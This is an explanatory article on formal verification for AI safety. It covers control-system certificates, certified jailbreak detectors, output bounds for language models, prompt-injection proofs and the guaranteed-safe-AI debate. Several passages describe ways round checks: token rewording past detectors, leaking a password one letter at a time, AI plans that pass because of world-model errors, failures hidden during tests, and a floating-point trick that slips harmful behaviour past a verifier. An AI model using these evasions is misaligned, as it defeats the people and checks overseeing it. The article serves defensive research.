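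So if x starts between −1 and 1, it is still in that range a minute later, and the same proof applies to every later minute. The range from −1 to 1 is an invariant set, a set of states that the system can't leave. If an invariant set contains every starting state and no failing state, the one-step proof guarantees that the system never fails, even in the worst case.

Engineers often describe such a set with a barrier function, which is zero or less on every starting state, positive on every failing state, and never goes from zero or less to positive in a single step. For the tank, B(x) = x² − 1 works. To prove that a system settles down, they can use a Lyapunov function, which falls at every step until the system reaches its resting state. Without the disturbance, x′ = 0.5x, so V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value each minute and the tank returns to its target. With the disturbance,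 x still moves closer to zero whenever it is more than 0.6 away.

Finding an invariant set is usually harder than checking one. The set of all acceptable states often isn't invariant. For example, a car one metre from a wall hasn't crashed, but it soon will if it is moving fast towards the wall.

Tools that have no invariant set can compute reachable sets. They enclose every state the system could be in after one step, start the next step from that enclosure, and repeat until the end of a chosen period. Errors compound with each step. If a tool bounds each term of the tank's formula separately, its enclosure after ten minutes extends 817 degrees either side of the target, although the actual temperature is by then at most about 0.6 degrees from the target.

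All these proofs depend on the model of the environment. If the heater breaks, or a cold night makes w as large as 2 degrees, the tank can fail without contradicting the proof.

### The 2026 competition for control systems

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 problems in which a neural network controls a physical system. Each tool had to bound the network's outputs and solve the differential equations that describe how the system moves between the network's decisions. The table shows five of the problems.

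| System | State variables | Neurons in the controller's hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | Proved by all four tools |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 6 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | Proved by two tools, unknown for one |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 10 s | Proved by three tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | Unknown |

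Together, the tools settled 10 of the 12 problems, including one on aircraft collision avoidance in which they simplified the pilot's choices. They settled some by finding violations. For example, three tools found a run in which a simulated aeroplane left its safe range.

The docking problem, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target, has gone unsolved for another year. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's enclosure grew too large to prove it, and JuliaReach could prove safety only after halving the range of starting speeds. CORA also proved that a controller balances a pole on a cart, but only for starting ranges 40% as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the original volume. That controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, so errors can compound over 500 steps.

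The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the time limits ranged from 0.4 to 40 seconds. A proof that a car is safe for five seconds doesn't rule out a crash in the sixth, but an invariant set would.

The training method greatly affected verification time. For the obstacle problem, the organisers supplied one controller trained in the ordinary way on single points and another trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

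The pendulum problem shows that a verdict can depend on assumptions about timing. Three tools modeled the network as updating its output every 0.05 seconds, as the problem specifies, and proved that the pendulum meets its requirement. immrax modeled the same network as reacting continuously and found a run that violates the requirement.

### Language models: small changes to a prompt

A chatbot's environment includes its users, and no equation predicts what they will type next. The safest choice is to let X contain every possible prompt, but most certificates cover far smaller sets.

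*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors that flag harmful requests. It uses randomised smoothing, but randomly changes tokens (words or parts of words) instead of adding noise to pixels. Across 50 harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02. This means an attacker who replaces about two tokens can't get the request past the smoothed detector.

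This is close to the most a certificate should cover for short requests. By a manual estimate, an attacker could replace 2.12 tokens on average before one more replacement might remove the harmful meaning. When each request was repeated five times, the estimate rose to 14.6 tokens, but the best certificate for a Llama-3-8B detector reached only 6.84. The results also depend on a very sensitive detector, which flags any input with a smoothed score above 0.000046. In a test on six examples, raising that threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certified radius to zero.

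A 20-token prompt has about 5 × 10¹¹ variants with at most two replaced tokens, assuming a vocabulary of 50,257. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length, so the certificate covers roughly one in 10⁸². Most of the uncertified prompts are gibberish, but they include every rewording that changes three or more words, which attackers can use.

Other certificates for smoothed prompts have similar limits. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes parts of the user's text and keeps the structural parts of the prompt fixed. On Llama-3, this cut the success rate of one class of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% was measured in tests, and the proof covers only prompts that differ from a given one in a limited number of tokens. The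 certificate in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) also assumes that an attack will probably stop working once k of its characters change. That is plausible for a computer-optimised string of odd symbols, but less so for a persuasive argument in plain English.

### Language models: regions of internal values

Researchers can certify a region of a model's internal values instead of changing the text. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* for three toxic-prompt classifiers built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the internal values that 10,000 toxic prompts produced just before the last layer and drew boxes around them. The last layer computes a weighted sum and passes it through an increasing function, so the lowest score in a box is always at a corner that is easy to find.

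Every arrangement of boxes contained points that the classifier would accept as harmless. Some of these points may not correspond to any text, but at least some of the failures were real, because some of the original toxic prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the classifiers' thresholds. Kezins and colleagues also fitted smooth probability distributions to the same data. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the classifiers caught 90% of the fitted distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, which may not match real toxic prompts well.

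The method covers only the last layer, so even a successful proof would not show whether a new toxic prompt lands in a certified region. Following regions through the earlier layers is much harder. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops ways to do this for models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. In BERT-tiny, regions built from sets of five paraphrases revealed differences between two parts of the model that did not appear in certificates for a small ball of values.

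*BlockCert* (2025) proves in the proof checker Lean how errors in separate blocks of a model add up, and applies the theorem to the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. The theorem requires a limit on how much each block can magnify an error. Nobody can yet prove useful limits for every block and every input, so the paper assumes them for TinyLlama, measures the errors on sample runs, and claims no guarantee for all inputs.

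### Language models: limits on what comes out

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's answer to a single prompt breaks a rule. The tool explores the tree of possible answers, always extending the most likely unfinished one. Suppose it has found complete answers with a total probability of 70% that obey the rule and 5% that break it. The remaining 25% could obey or break the rule, so the model breaks it with a probability between 5% and 30%. This range is valid whenever the tool stops, and it narrows as the search continues.

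They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, with answers of at most 32 tokens. They called a prompt "safe" if the model's answers followed the rule at least 90% of the time, which allows up to one failure in ten. On toxicity, Llama-3.3-70B was provably safe on one prompt and provably risky on 279, and the tool couldn't classify the other 20. Most prompts had adversarial instructions attached, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. Longer answers would take much more computation, because the number of likely partial answers grows quickly with length.

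A lower bound alone is easier to prove. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes one for the probability of harmful output on a fixed prompt. Like the lower bound from importance sampling, this bound can't show that a model is safe.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do cover every prompt. Their system checks each answer y from the main model L against a small "guide" model G, which has learned only from text on the permitted topic and never sees the user's prompt x. In the simplest version, the system returns y only if

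L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where N is the length of y and k sets how strict the check is. The system therefore returns y with at most the probability on the right-hand side. The prompt x doesn't appear there, so no attacker can raise that limit by choosing a clever prompt.

They tested this on medical questions with Llama-3-8B, treating answers on other topics as forbidden. The model scored 73.4% without the check, 66.7% with the limit set at one in 100,000 for each forbidden answer in a test collection, and 47.7% with it set at one in ten billion. The limit applies to each exact text separately. If a trillion texts all explain how to commit tax fraud, a limit of one in ten billion for each still allows the system to produce one of them every time. Adding up the limits over all forbidden texts would bound the chance of producing any of them, but there are far too many to list.

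### Proofs that don't depend on the model

Another option is to avoid proving anything about the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) studies AI agents that read untrusted text, such as emails, that may contain instructions hidden by an attacker. Its proofs assume the attacker can choose how the model responds to those instructions. This is a relaxation of the whole model, since it allows behaviour that the real model might never show, and it works for models of any size.

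The question is then whether the surrounding software stops the agent from leaking more than a reference agent would. The project proved some of its 25 example designs secure and refuted the rest, and checked all the reasoning in about 31,600 lines of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It found that the agent's powers have to be locked before it first reads untrusted text. The method deals only with leaks, and it covers only agents that fix their plan before reading such text, not those whose model chooses every action as it goes.

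### Writing the failure check

A leak is relatively easy to define. In a discussion of Christiano's 2018 ideas about worst-case guarantees, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that verification seemed to have a deal-breaker, because nobody can write down a good specification of what we want. Christiano agreed that it looked that way at first. One of his suggestions was to train a slow but reliable model of a human overseer and use it as the failure check. The check could be slow because developers would use it only to verify a faster model.

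Shah objected that most verification methods assume unlimited, fast access to the check, while consulting this one would take a lot of resources. Christiano replied that if the check needs somewhat more resources than the model, verification should need only somewhat more as well. Shah's underlying worry was that a worst-case guarantee needs orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and that the ratio grows as the environment becomes more complex. Christiano doubted that this was always true. If acceptable behaviour is so easy that even a random model shows it, while the task itself takes nearly all of a model's capacity, verification might add little to the resources needed for training.

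The results on control systems support Christiano's hope that developers can train networks to be easy to verify, since CORA took 2.3 seconds instead of 412 to verify a controller trained this way. But the failure check for that controller was a simple formula for the obstacle's position. A relaxation can analyse a formula or a network over a whole region at once. If the check is a person or a program whose code the verifier can't inspect, the verifier can only test one case at a time. Wadhwa and colleagues accept any program as a check, so their tool has to work through individual answers.

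Automated checks often miss harm. One reason is that a rule that looks only at the answer ignores the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a good answer to "How often is a tax report due?" but terrible advice for someone who asks how often to shower. Wadhwa and colleagues checked for leaks by looking for 3,294 specific email addresses, so a model could reveal any other address without breaking the rule. An agent could also leak a password one letter at a time, in messages that each look harmless.

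Checks can also flag harmless outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues used a list of code patterns to find insecure programs, but such a pattern may match code that another part of the program makes safe. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it is secure. Widening a check to catch more harm usually produces more false alarms, and a system that has to avoid every flagged output may no longer be useful.

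Learned checks have both problems. Kezins and colleagues effectively defined harm by their 10,000 examples of toxic text, so their certificates don't cover topics missing from those examples, such as help with weapons. Their most accurate classifier, based on Llama, was also the hardest to specify. A box around its toxic examples contained only 23% of new toxic examples.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

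In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argued that powerful AI systems should come with the kind of guarantee engineers want for aircraft. They proposed three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

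Unlike testing, a proof can rule out very rare failures and failures that a model hides during tests. Its assumptions are also explicit, so outsiders can inspect the world model and object to it. A powerful but untrusted AI could design a small controller, or a plan for one task, and write a proof that the controller or plan is safe. A simple program could then check the proof, which would not have to cover a huge network.

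Critics mainly doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems, such as the human body, that are too complex to model or measure in enough detail. A proof that a new molecule harms nobody would need an accurate model of everyone who might encounter it. Much simpler models can be wrong too. Anthropic's testers, for example, found that exercises they had thought were isolated had an internet connection.

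Supporters can answer that a world model only has to be cautious. The tank's model allows for every disturbance of up to 0.3 degrees without predicting the weather. Developers can also monitor the system and switch to a simple backup when observations contradict the model, provided the backup acts in time. This works well for a tank or a power grid but is less convincing for an AI that talks to millions of people, because a model cautious enough to include every human reaction would probably rule out almost everything the AI could do.

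A capable AI also makes errors in the world model more dangerous. If it searches through millions of plans for one that passes the verifier, it may select a plan that passes because of an error in the model. Requiring plans to be safe under many different world models helps, unless all of them share the error.

Developers can build systems with an invariant set in mind and reject any they can't verify. Because they don't need to verify every possible program, they can do this even though, as some critics point out from computability theory, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever do something forbidden.

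The work of writing proofs used to be another strong objection. Dickson expected that AI wouldn't help much with verification until it was too late. That looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics, now that OpenAI's AI has produced a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If AI can write proofs at that level, long proofs about software and controllers may become much easier to produce.

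Better proof-writing doesn't solve the problems with world models and specifications. Mathematicians agree on the exact statement of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a proof checker can verify a claimed refutation. But a checker will also accept a correct proof that an AI satisfies a badly written specification. AI can help draft specifications and look for gaps in them, but people still have to decide whether a specification matches what they meant.

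### When the deployed network rounds differently

Even with a perfect world model and specification, the proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use, because it usually assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results.

In single precision, a common number format, each addition can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a unit that adds up 150,528 terms, the total error can in theory reach 0.9% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. Errors mostly cancel, so around 0.002% is more typical, but a worst-case guarantee still has to allow for 0.9% unless someone proves a smaller bound.

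An attacker can use a small rounding error to get harmful behavior past a verifier. Suppose a network computes s = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, which is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in single precision. Another unit computes ReLU(y − 10s), where y is a harmful signal between 0 and 10. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can prove that this unit always outputs 0 and so blocks the signal, but in single precision the unit outputs y. The networks that Szász and colleagues built exploit differences of this general kind.

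Many verifiers round their upper bounds up and their lower bounds down. This accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors but not for those of the deployed network. To cover both, the verifier can widen the range of every sum by the largest possible rounding error, using a formula that holds for any order of addition. In the attacker's network, s could then be anything from 0 to 1 or beyond, and the proof would correctly fail. Developers can also deploy a network that uses only whole numbers. Addition is then exact in any order, as long as the numbers stay within the machine's limits, and the verifier can analyse the same arithmetic the machine performs.

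For a control system, slack in the invariant set can absorb rounding errors. The tank's temperature difference stays within 0.8 degrees after each step, and the invariant set allows 1 degree. Rounding could therefore shift the result by up to 0.2 degrees every minute, for as long as the system runs, without breaking the guarantee.
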